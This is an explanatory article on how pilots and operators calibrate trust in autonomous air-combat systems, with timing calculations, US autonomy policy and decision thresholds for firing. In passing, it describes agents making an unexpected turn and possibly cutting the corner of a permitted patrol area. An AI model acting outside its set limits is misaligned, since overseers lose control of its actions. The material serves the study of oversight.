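# Trust calibration in military air combat: how pilots and operators rely on autonomous systems, and what misjudged trust costs

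## What pilots are asked to trust, and what calibrated trust means

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable that system is for the task at hand. In military air combat, the people are pilots and the ground operators who direct aircraft and weapons. The systems are programs that fly a fighter, steer an uncrewed aircraft beside it, pull a jet away from the ground, or suggest what to attack. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the study of misplaced trust in machines to the 1980s, when the concern was computerised decision aids and nuclear power stations. Air combat adds time pressure and an opponent with a strong incentive to make the machine fail.

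In a dogfight, which is air combat close enough for the pilots to see each other, software could fly a fighter jet as it manoeuvres to get behind its opponent. The pilot on board would study a display to work out which of several enemy aircraft matters most, and send orders to uncrewed jets some distance away. This division of work comes from *ACE*, the page for the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The pilot, as "mission commander", sets the overall strategy and chooses targets and weapons, while the software handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics.

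No squadron fights like this yet, but the scene shows why it is hard to decide how much to trust the software. A pilot who keeps checking the flying has no attention left for commanding, so the software brings no benefit. But if the pilot never checks, they cannot catch a mistake by the software flying the aircraft they are in.

### Four kinds of system

A fighter may carry several kinds of automation at once. They differ in who supervises them and in what happens when the software makes a mistake, so a pilot who has learned how far to trust one has learned little about how far to trust the others.

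The software in the dogfight is a tactical autopilot that manoeuvres a crewed fighter in combat while the pilot does other tasks. The pilot supervises it and can, at least in principle, take back the controls. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call this kind of arrangement human-on-the-loop, meaning that the software acts independently while a person receives reports on its state and gives guidance. They recommend it where human decisions may come too slowly, but in those situations the pilot's corrections may also come too late. A bad manoeuvre can lose the fight or fly the jet into the ground with the pilot aboard. So far only test aircraft fly this way, including the X-62A, a modified F-16.

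A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters and carries out a pilot's or ground operator's orders with some autonomy. Its supervisor is elsewhere and follows what it does mainly through a data link. Moscioni (2025), a former Navy pilot, writes in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* that the human has to trust it to manoeuvre properly in combat, keep its distance from friendly aircraft, and go for the correct enemy. Because nobody is on board, the people at risk are those in the aircraft around it and in whatever its missile hits. Hitting a friendly aircraft would be fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

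An automatic safety system monitors the pilot, rather than the pilot monitoring it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter to stop it hitting the ground and then hands control back. Nobody approves the manoeuvre at the time. The pilot trusts the system in advance by leaving it switched on. It can fail by not acting when the aircraft is about to crash, or by intervening when there is no need. Pilots call an intervention they judge unneeded or too early a nuisance activation, and after enough of these a pilot may switch the system off.

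A decision-support system identifies, ranks or recommends, and leaves the action to a person. It might label a radar contact as hostile, or put a building at the top of a list of targets. In Hobbs and Li's terms, the human is in the loop because nothing happens without human approval. They add that the human must have time to evaluate the recommendation. Without that time, the person can still approve the recommendation but can't check it. A wrong recommendation harms someone only if a person accepts it, so these systems look like the safest of the four on paper, but whether they are depends almost entirely on how that person treats the output.

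Real designs mix these kinds. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, proposes a flight-management system that recommends courses of action, coordinates CCAs and acts within limits authorised in advance. Midwood, who works at Canada's defence research agency, wants the cockpit to show plainly whether the system is advising, asking for consent or using its emergency authority. That seems right, since a pilot who judges the software's reliability correctly can still be mistaken about whether they or the software is flying.

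### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

The concepts come from general research on automation, mainly from two articles. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Hobbs and Li report this as the field's definition. A pilot who could check every output in time, or who had nothing at stake, would not need to trust the system.

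Reliance and compliance are behaviors, not states of mind. Reliance is what a person does with the system, such as leaving the tactical autopilot in control. Compliance is acting on a system's alert or recommendation, such as breaking off an attack because a warning sounds.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) also deals with behaviour. It distinguishes ordinary use of automation from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation where one should not, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who have to work with the result. Mehrotra and colleagues name overtrust and undertrust as a major reason for misuse and disuse. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less. A pilot's good judgement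 cannot make up for abuse that leaves the pilot an impossible job.

Overtrust is an attitude and misuse is an action, but much of the literature doesn't consistently distinguish them. In 1994, one early study in Mehrotra and colleagues' history defined calibration as the relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability, while Lee and Moray defined it as the correspondence between a person's *trust* and the automation's capability. Midwood, writing in 2026, defines calibrated trust as appropriately matched reliance. The choice of definition matters for measurement, because trust can be recorded with a questionnaire and reliance with a flight recorder. Here, "calibration" refers to trust rather than reliance.

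Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to report. A pilot might fire on a contact that the display labels hostile without looking at the evidence that it is friendly, or overlook an aircraft in plain view because the display doesn't show it. Mehrotra and colleagues report that early studies of decision aids found users following advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. They also describe work by Knee and Schryver, who thought that consistent good performance was part of the cause. When a machine does well at a task its operator does not fully understand, the operator may slip into what they called "blind reliance". If so, the rare failures of a more reliable system can be harder to catch.

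According to Hobbs and Li, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after its first mistake. A pilot can therefore go from overtrust to undertrust within one flight even though the system's reliability hasn't changed. Hobbs and Li distinguish three sources of trust. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system, situational trust comes from the circumstances, and dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, which they link to culture and personality. Only learned trust is directly connected to how well the system works, and only if the experience was of the right kind.

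#### Right on average, wrong in the case at hand

The words "in the task at hand" matter in the definition of calibration, as an invented example shows. An identification aid labels 1,000 radar contacts and gets 950 right. A pilot who expects it to be right 95 per cent of the time has perfectly calibrated trust over the whole set. But 900 of the contacts are ordinary, and the aid gets 9 of those wrong. The other 100 are hard to identify, perhaps because the aircraft do not answer identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio interrogation and reply that forces use to recognise friendly aircraft. The aid gets 41 of these wrong.

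$$\frac{891 + 59}{1000} = 95\%, \qquad \frac{891}{900} = 99\%, \qquad \frac{59}{100} = 59\%$$

On ordinary contacts the pilot undertrusts the aid slightly, expecting it to be right 95 per cent of the time when it is right 99 per cent of the time. On the awkward tenth of contacts, which are the most likely to get someone killed, the pilot overtrusts it by 36 percentage points. The average does not show that this tenth accounts for 41 of the 50 errors, or 82 per cent.

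This pilot lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the pilot's trust had high resolution, it would drop when the aid met an awkward contact and recover afterwards, instead of staying at 95 per cent throughout. Mehrotra and colleagues credit Lee and See's 2004 article with the first conceptual model to relate calibration, resolution and the capability of the automation. Resolution may be more useful than calibration in combat, because knowing that a system is generally good doesn't much help a pilot who can't tell when its performance has dropped.

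A pilot could acquire resolution partly from the machine, if it can show how uncertain its outputs are, and partly from having seen it fail. Midwood recommends that training include false alarms, missed detections, lost communications and conflicting recommendations. Hobbs and Li describe a 2005 chess tournament for teams of humans and computers, won by a team that had neither a grandmaster nor the most advanced program. They attribute the win to the team's readiness to trust its programs, together with training that had exposed the programs' flaws. Chess players, however, have more time than pilots to decide which program to believe.

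#### What people say and what they do

Users' reported trust in a system does not always match their behaviour. In a 1994 experiment, Bauhs and Cooke gave users of an expert system information about how it worked. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, this helped to calibrate users' confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A researcher who had asked only about confidence would have reported a success. In a 2008 defence study of a combat identification aid, by contrast, participants who knew the aid's reliability both trusted it and relied on it more than participants who did not.

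Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. Hobbs and Li mention that an operator may rely on automation more when overwhelmed with work, and they class this as situational trust. It could equally be reliance without trust. An overloaded pilot may hand the flying to software for lack of attention, while thinking no better of it than before. An observer could not tell the two cases apart. Orders can have the same effect, if a commander requires crews to keep a system switched on whatever they think of it. A pilot may also sincerely report trusting the autopilot and still keep a hand close to the stick. What pilots say is therefore evidence about trust, while what they do is evidence about reliance, and inferring either one from the other requires an argument.

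### What has flown, and what is in service

Auto GCAS has been in service in the US F-16 fleet since 2014. The two American CCA types had each fired a missile in a test by December 2026, but neither was in operational service.

They are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, also called Vengeance, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, called Fury. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). A YFQ-42A crashed early in 2026, and tests of the type were paused. The Air Force still ordered both aircraft into production on 17 June, four months ahead of schedule, and dropped the Y that marks a prototype. It then planned for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics,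 Anduril* (2026). By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, which Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, describes as an increase over its recent plans.

The Air Force ordered the airframes before choosing the software. Six companies are in the pool of autonomy suppliers, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) began a competition with two six-month rounds. The Air Force expects to name a primary supplier by summer 2027, and will pay the full licence fee only for a product that meets users' needs and incorporates their feedback. It also wants to be able to move software from one aircraft to another. This is sensible purchasing, but it makes trust harder to calibrate. What a pilot learns about a Fury in 2026 is largely about the software it is running at the time, and different software in the same airframe may fail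 in different situations.

The first live firing came in July 2026, and the official photograph of the YFQ-44A on its firing flight, by Healy (2026), in *Test phase*, is dated 10 July. The aircraft launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Military Times described the missile as inert, which for a missile in flight means that it carried no live warhead. The target was digital, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, so there was no aircraft to hit or misidentify. Earlier flights with inert missiles had tested handling and the data link between aircraft and weapon. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* reports that the aircraft carried out the weapon sequence after a human operator had authorised it, and the U.S. Air Force stressed that it was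 keeping human oversight of weapon release. The test is good evidence that the aircraft releases a missile when told to, but it does not bear very directly on any of the things Moscioni says a pilot must trust a CCA with.

In October an F-22 pilot commanded an FQ-44 in flight for the first time, using what Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, calls high-level directives. *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (Chip.pl, 2026) reports that the pilot sent tactical orders and changed them during the flight, while the software worked out path, speed, height and manoeuvre for simulated combat tasks. This is fairly close to the scenario DARPA began with, except that the software was flying an aircraft other than the pilot's own. The flight involved one fighter and one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose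 the delays in the system, how often the pilot had to intervene, or how the workload grows as drones are added. Those are the figures one would want for judging calibration. Chip.pl also notes that a CCA that loses its link would probably keep flying safely and following its earlier instructions, but would get no new target data or orders.

*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 in November from an internal weapons bay, which no comparable drone had done. The target was again digital. Both types were then due at Emerald Flag, a December exercise in Florida, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Two of each flew there. In September, an officer of the unit that experiments with them had said that CCAs had not yet taken part in a large-force exercise "for real", according to UA.News'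 *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*. Before Emerald Flag, experience of using them in numbers came from simulators.

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, thinks simulators are the right place to start building trust. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he told a meeting in July that Military Times covered. He said that in simulated battles the side with CCAs was winning heavily and losing no crewed fighters, though he gave no figures. He also recalled asking the people developing CCA tactics why they met so little resistance. A young fighter pilot answered that the machines were going to save their lives. The trust Kendall described goes well beyond what any record in the air supports. Kendall himself feared the opposite error, that the Air Force would use early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to retreat.

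Public reports suggest that other countries are at a similar stage. Rogoway mentions test firings by Turkey's Kızılelma drone and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Britain has unveiled a loyal-wingman programme called Storm Fighter. General Atomics plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Kendall said China is working on the same capability, and he thought opposing CCAs might soon fight each other.

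## How much time a human has to intervene

A pilot can correct a machine's mistake only if there is enough time to do so before it causes harm. In air combat, the time available ranges from a fraction of a second to several days, depending on the decision. A pilot has hardly any time to override software that is flying a dogfight, while an officer approving a strike on a bridge may have a week.

### Five decisions and the time each one leaves

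Most of the times in this table are calculated from round numbers to show orders of magnitude. The calculations assume that two fighters approach each other at a combined 1,200 mph, or 20 miles a minute, and that an air-to-air missile averages 2,000 mph.

| Decision | Time available | Subsecond? |
|---|---|---|
| Close manoeuvre and gun use | About 1.1 seconds before two jets 2,000 feet apart meet; under 0.1 second for a gun shot at a crossing target | Often |
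| Missile evasion | 3.6 seconds if the missile is 2 miles away, 18 seconds if it is 10 miles away | Only the timing of the last turn |
| Missile shot beyond visual range | 90 seconds while the range falls from 60 miles to 30 | No |
| Consent to a CCA's weapon release | The same 90 seconds at long range, less the link delay and the pilot's other work | Only in a close fight |
| Approval of a ground target | Hours or days for a building; about 26 seconds to call off a missile already in flight | No |

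Firing the gun can leave a human the least time to intervene. A 50-foot fighter flying at 600 mph crosses the line of fire in about 0.06 seconds, which is too fast for a person to time the shot but not for software. A pilot who has settled in behind an opponent, however, may hold the target in the sights for several seconds.

Evading a missile involves both slow and fast decisions. The pilot usually has time to see the warning, release decoys and begin a turn. The last hard turn must be timed to within perhaps a second, so a pilot who has handed the evasion to software can't check the timing soon enough to correct it.

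Beyond visual range, 90 seconds is long enough to ask a controller about a contact or interrogate it again with IFF, but waiting is risky because the opponent can fire too.

The pilot also has to answer a CCA's request for consent within the same 90 seconds. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, cites Frank Kendall's idea that up to five drones might accompany one fighter. If all five requested permission to fire at once, the pilot would have 18 seconds for each request, with no time left for flying. Enemark also cites an analyst who doubted that fighter pilots in action have time to manage such drones at all. Here the shortage of time comes mostly from the number of drones per pilot, which an air force chooses.

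A fixed ground target doesn't move, so the time available to review it depends on how many other targets are waiting. Some Israeli intelligence officers have described spending about 20 seconds on a recommended target. After launch, the missile's flight time sets the limit. A missile that averages 700 mph covers five miles in about 26 seconds, and if a civilian walks into the target area during that time, the operator has only the remaining seconds to divert it.

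### What an intervention takes

An intervention has several steps, and their times add up:

$$t_{\text{intervene}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{move}} + t_{\text{aircraft}}$$

In its long-standing advice to pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft and turn away from it. The pilot needs 0.1 seconds to see an object, 6 to recognise it as an aircraft on a collision course, 4 to decide which way to turn, and 0.4 to move the controls. The aircraft takes another 2 seconds to respond. Recognising the danger and deciding what to do take up 80 per cent of the total, while moving the controls faster would save at most 0.4 seconds.

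Those are planning figures for ordinary flying. A fighter pilot expects the other aircraft to be there and has a more responsive jet. At the fast end, people in laboratories take roughly 0.2 seconds to respond to a signal they are waiting for when they already know which button to press. The time a fighter pilot needs to take a jet back from combat software must lie between the planning and laboratory figures, though neither is a direct measurement of it.

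A test in real aircraft supplies the other side of the comparison. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the software-flown X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph in nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler does not specify whether 1,200 mph was the speed of each jet or the rate at which the gap closed. The closing rate is much more likely, since it implies about 600 mph for each aircraft, while 1,200 mph apiece would be far above the speed of sound and very unusual in a dogfight. On that reading:

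$$1{,}200 \text{ mph} = 1{,}760 \text{ ft/s}, \qquad \frac{2{,}000 \text{ ft}}{1{,}760 \text{ ft/s}} \approx 1.14 \text{ s}$$

If each jet really was flying at 1,200 mph, the time halves to 0.57 seconds. The jets never came closer than 2,000 feet, so the 1.14 seconds is the margin they would have had if one had turned into the other's path at that moment.

At the civil allowance of 12.5 seconds, the pilot would have had to start reacting when the jets were 22,000 feet apart, a little over four miles. That comparison is unfair to a test pilot, so take the most favourable case instead. The pilot wants to shift the jet just 100 feet off its path, and the jet instantly pulls seven times the acceleration of gravity in the right direction, about 225 feet per second squared. The time this takes follows from the distance covered under constant acceleration:

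$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100}{225}} \approx 0.94 \text{ s}, \qquad 1.14 - 0.94 = 0.20 \text{ s}$$

The pilot has 0.2 seconds left to notice, understand, decide and move the stick. In a laboratory, people take that long just to press a known button, and the jet also needs time to reach seven g, so a person cannot correct a wrong move at that distance.

The X-62A's safety pilots could disconnect the software at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The switch was useful mainly when an approach began to look wrong, several seconds before an error was certain. Waiting for that certainty would make it too late to intervene, but disconnecting at the first doubt would stop many manoeuvres that were fine.

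Learning software makes the second step, understanding, harder. A CCA test pilot writes in War on the Rocks that aircrews have traditionally treated surprising behaviour as a malfunction. An agent that finds its own solutions can be surprising and still correct, so the supervisor has to work out whether the behaviour is a fault. On the first live flight of one CCA's autonomy software, the agent only had to hold an altitude and speed within a set area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot commanded a heading planned beforehand. He had an expert on call and was not under fire.

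#### The delay on the link

For an uncrewed aircraft, signal travel time also counts. Operators see the situation as it was, and their orders arrive late. Enemark puts the extra delay of a satellite link between continents at "only a few seconds". If the delay is three seconds, two jets closing at 1,760 feet per second get one mile nearer in that time. An operator on another continent therefore cannot intervene in a manoeuvre when the jets are 2,000 feet apart. For the missile with 26 seconds to fly, the same three seconds use up more than a tenth of the time for calling it off.

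A pilot ten miles from a CCA has a much better link. The radio signal takes about 0.00005 seconds to arrive, so nearly all the delay comes from encoding, processing and waiting for a slot on the network. Enemark adds that short links are harder for an enemy to jam. Even with a perfect link, the pilot would still need time to respond.

### Trust granted in advance

When there isn't enough time to check the software's output, the pilot or commander has to decide in advance how far to trust it. Auto GCAS, with its 1.5-second limit, is the everyday example. The decision to trust a system rests on testing, operating limits, rules of engagement (a force's orders about when and against whom it may use weapons), and finally the choice to switch the system on.

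Testing estimates the software's reliability under the conditions tested, and operating limits are meant to keep the software within those conditions. Enemark lists limits on how long a weapon may operate, where it may go, and which types of target it may identify and engage. Software can follow even simple-sounding limits in unexpected ways. The CCA test pilot describes a routine patrol in which one corner of the permitted area becomes unavailable. A human adjusts the route slightly. For the agent, the number of possible routes increases enormously, and it may start cutting the corner to cover more ground.

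Limits can also provide some of the resolution that a pilot has no time to exercise in flight. The hypothetical identification aid described earlier was right on 99 per cent of ordinary contacts and 59 per cent of awkward ones. A pilot with a minute to spare can question its answer on an awkward contact. A commander who must authorise it beforehand can do something similar by limiting it to aircraft that fit the ordinary pattern and leaving the rest to a person. This works only if the software can distinguish awkward contacts from ordinary ones, which testers would need to measure separately from its general accuracy.

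Midwood accepts advance authorisation for emergencies in which a person could not respond in time, on four conditions: certification, a clear announcement to the pilot that the system is acting, bounded action, and a record that investigators can audit. One such emergency is a pilot losing consciousness, when a system that waits for a lengthy confirmation would be of little use. The conditions apply reasonably well to a tactical autopilot but less well to weapons, because a recovery manoeuvre ends once the aircraft is in level flight, while the consequences of a missile hitting the wrong aircraft have no such natural limit.

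The test pilot in War on the Rocks wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents, separate from the manual for any one airframe. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, since a task that any pilot finds easy may be very different from what the agent has practised. It would express the risk as a probability and include the operator's spare attention in the calculation. It follows from the arithmetic above that the same CCA, with the same software, should have a narrower authorisation when its supervisor is busy, because the supervisor will be able to stop fewer of its errors.

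### "In the loop" and "on the loop" when time is short

If the human does nothing, an aircraft with a human in the loop does not release its weapon, but one with a human on the loop carries out the attack.

If checking takes longer than the situation allows, the person in the loop must either let the chance pass or approve without checking. In the records, an unchecked approval looks the same as a considered decision. The person on the loop sees the action only after it is over. A veto that nobody can use in time gives no more protection than having no veto, and it may do harm if the designers counted on it when they decided how reliable the software had to be.

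A pilot can also be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another within the same few seconds. For example, the pilot might consent to an attack on a particular fighter and then let the tactical autopilot fly the approach. Any description of the human's role therefore needs to specify the decision and how much time the human has to intervene.

American military doctrine is moving from systems in which a human initiates actions towards systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved revised targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing them. The document describes the first kind of system as current practice and the second as a future development. It raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous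 systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true alongside the passages on AI initiating actions, which come from a chapter about the future.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, 3000.09, is the main American policy on these questions. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including crewed armed aircraft. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023.

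The directive has three categories that matter here. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A radar-guided missile belongs in this group, even though nobody can check what it does in its last seconds. An autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (the directive, quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Enemark thinks armed loyal wingmen belong in this last category, but that depends on how the Air Force uses them. A CCA that fires only at a target its pilot has chosen would fit the semi-autonomous category better.

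The directive's central requirement is that designers build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when deciding to use force. It does not require a human to approve each attack. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", which may be accurate in practice but goes beyond what the text requires.

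The directive mostly adds procedure. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 edition added a flowchart of these decisions and a working group to help with them, according to Breaking Defense, and kept a waiver for urgent military need. By 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review. The directive also exempts from this review some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one, so its drafters had already accepted, for defensive weapons, the argument that humans may have too little time to intervene.

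National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command and that commanders at every level are personally accountable. As far as public sources show, the Pentagon has not issued a new version, and the 2023 edition still applies.

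Outsiders disagree about what the update should do. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and target-recommendation software, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops (Gallego, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing categories, which people routinely confuse.

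Congress may write part of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June for the 2027 defence bill would require human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, adequate monitoring data, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which would help considerably with calibrating trust. The House version was less specific, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that work on a negotiated final version was under way. A jet with a working disconnect switch could meet the requirement for a means of intervening and still leave its pilot only 0.2 seconds to use it.

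### The dispute over consent to each attack

Those who want a human to consent to each attack can argue from calibration. Testing measures how often software is wrong over many cases, but a person looking at a particular contact may notice that it is an airliner. Advance authorisation removes that check in the cases where the average error rate is misleading. Enemark adds the moral argument that AI can neither make moral decisions nor bear responsibility for them, so a human must be able to override it in time to prevent an unjust harm. He thinks that a person forced by events to rely on a machine has not really trusted it, and that responsibility for the result becomes hollow.

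Campaigners also doubt that the Pentagon will restrain itself. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The group's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) pointed to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. He was referring to large general-purpose models, so his judgement is weak evidence about specialised software for flying a fighter. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

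The main argument for authorisation in advance is that a person may have no time to check. Requiring consent then means either losing fights or approving attacks without scrutiny, and the blame for those approvals falls on someone who could not have known better. Enemark's own example of a rushed pilot who overlooks a civilian aircraft on a list of targets supports this side as much as his. CSIS adds that most of today's drones become useless once an enemy jams the link to their operators. Under a strict consent rule, jamming a CCA's link would leave it unable to attack. CSIS also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in Ukraine. International limits look unlikely to remove that pressure, since CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the United States, China and Russia all declined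 to sign a joint declaration on military AI.

Supporters of consent can reply that a shortage of time is often a reason to use fewer drones per pilot, or not to use the weapon there. Also, nobody can intervene when a CCA with a broken link makes a mistake. Supporters of advance authorisation answer that using fewer drones or withholding weapons also leads to deaths among the crews the CCAs were meant to protect. CSIS wants the experience to come from training and exercises that the United States controls, which is a more modest proposal than its language about caution suggests.

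A third option is to speed up the human with an interface that connects a pilot's brain directly to the drones. Enemark rejects such interfaces, partly because they would weaken the pilot's moral agency and partly because a captured pilot might lose the protection that the laws of war give to someone out of the fight.

The two camps disagree less about flying than about firing. Enemark sees no serious ethical problem in letting software take off, navigate and manoeuvre, which is where most subsecond decisions occur. The CCA test pilot imagines an agent that might one day handle a whole flight "except for target selection and weapon employment". At long range, a pilot has tens of seconds to decide whether to fire, so speed alone does not justify removing the pilot's consent. The argument from speed is much stronger for a CCA in a dogfight, or for defence against many missiles at once.

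Even in a dogfight, a pilot could consent to an attack on one particular aircraft and let the software decide when to fire. It then matters how long that consent stays valid. If the two aircraft are closing at 1,200 mph, they will be five miles closer 15 seconds after the pilot consents, and a third aircraft, possibly a friendly one, may have entered the fight.

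## The costs of trusting too much and too little

Suppose the display labels that third aircraft hostile. A pilot who trusts the label too much may shoot down a friend, and one who trusts it too little may leave an enemy free to shoot first. These losses are seldom equal, so a pilot who knows exactly how reliable the label is still doesn't know whether to act on it. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, that choice depends on the chance of each error weighted by the harm it would do.

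### How sure is sure enough

Let $p$ be the chance that a "hostile" label is right. Attacking an aircraft that is not hostile costs $C_{\text{false}}$, compared with leaving it alone. Sparing a real attacker costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, compared with shooting it down. A pilot who fires pays the first cost if the label is wrong, and a pilot who holds fire pays the second if the label is right. The expected costs are therefore:

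$$\text{fire: } (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \qquad\qquad \text{hold fire: } p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

Firing is better when its expected cost is lower. Solving for $p$ gives a threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, and the pilot should fire whenever the label is more likely right than wrong. If attacking the wrong aircraft is 20 times as bad as sparing an attacker, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.952. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but the threshold always rises with this factor. Doubling it to 40 would roughly halve the share of wrong labels that a pilot could accept.

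Doctors face the same choice when a patient may need treatment before the diagnosis is certain. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable an illness must be to justify treating it. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their derivation, which starts from the value of four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who is ill or healthy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and cancer as examples. A doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but will want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

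### The same aid in different skies

The value of $p$ depends partly on the identification aid and partly on who else is flying. Take an invented aid that labels 95 per cent of hostile aircraft "hostile" and wrongly gives the same label to 5 per cent of all others. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent whatever the mix of traffic. Here is what it does with 2,000 contacts:

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Right "hostile" labels | Wrong "hostile" labels | $p$ |
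|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 950 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 5 per cent | 95 | 95 | 0.50 |

When half the contacts are hostile, a "hostile" label has a 0.95 probability of being correct. That easily justifies firing if a mistaken attack is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile contact. If a mistaken attack is 20 times as bad, firing requires a probability of about 0.952, so the label falls just short. When only one contact in 20 is hostile, half the "hostile" labels are wrong. Firing on them is then no better than holding fire if the two errors are equally bad, and is a serious mistake if a mistaken attack is 20 times as bad.

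A pilot who learned to trust this aid over a battlefield full of enemy aircraft would overtrust its "hostile" labels from the start of a patrol among mostly friendly ones, even though the aid's error rate for each kind of aircraft hadn't changed. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) adds that a supervisor can't even tell from a test accuracy figure whether the current case resembles the ones in the test.

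Statisticians call $p$ the positive predictive value. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, an experiment with alarms for faulty products, the better alarm had a value of 0.9 when half of the products were faulty. If only 5 per cent had been faulty, the same error rates would have given a value of about 0.32. Someone who still trusted the alarm as much as the experiment justified would overestimate its positive predictive value nearly threefold.

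In a real war, friendly aircraft can outnumber enemy targets by far more than in this example. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the ground-based Patriot system engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, the invented aid would produce about 200 wrong labels for every right one, so $p$ would be about 0.005. For $p$ to reach 0.95, the aid could mislabel only one friendly aircraft in 80,000.

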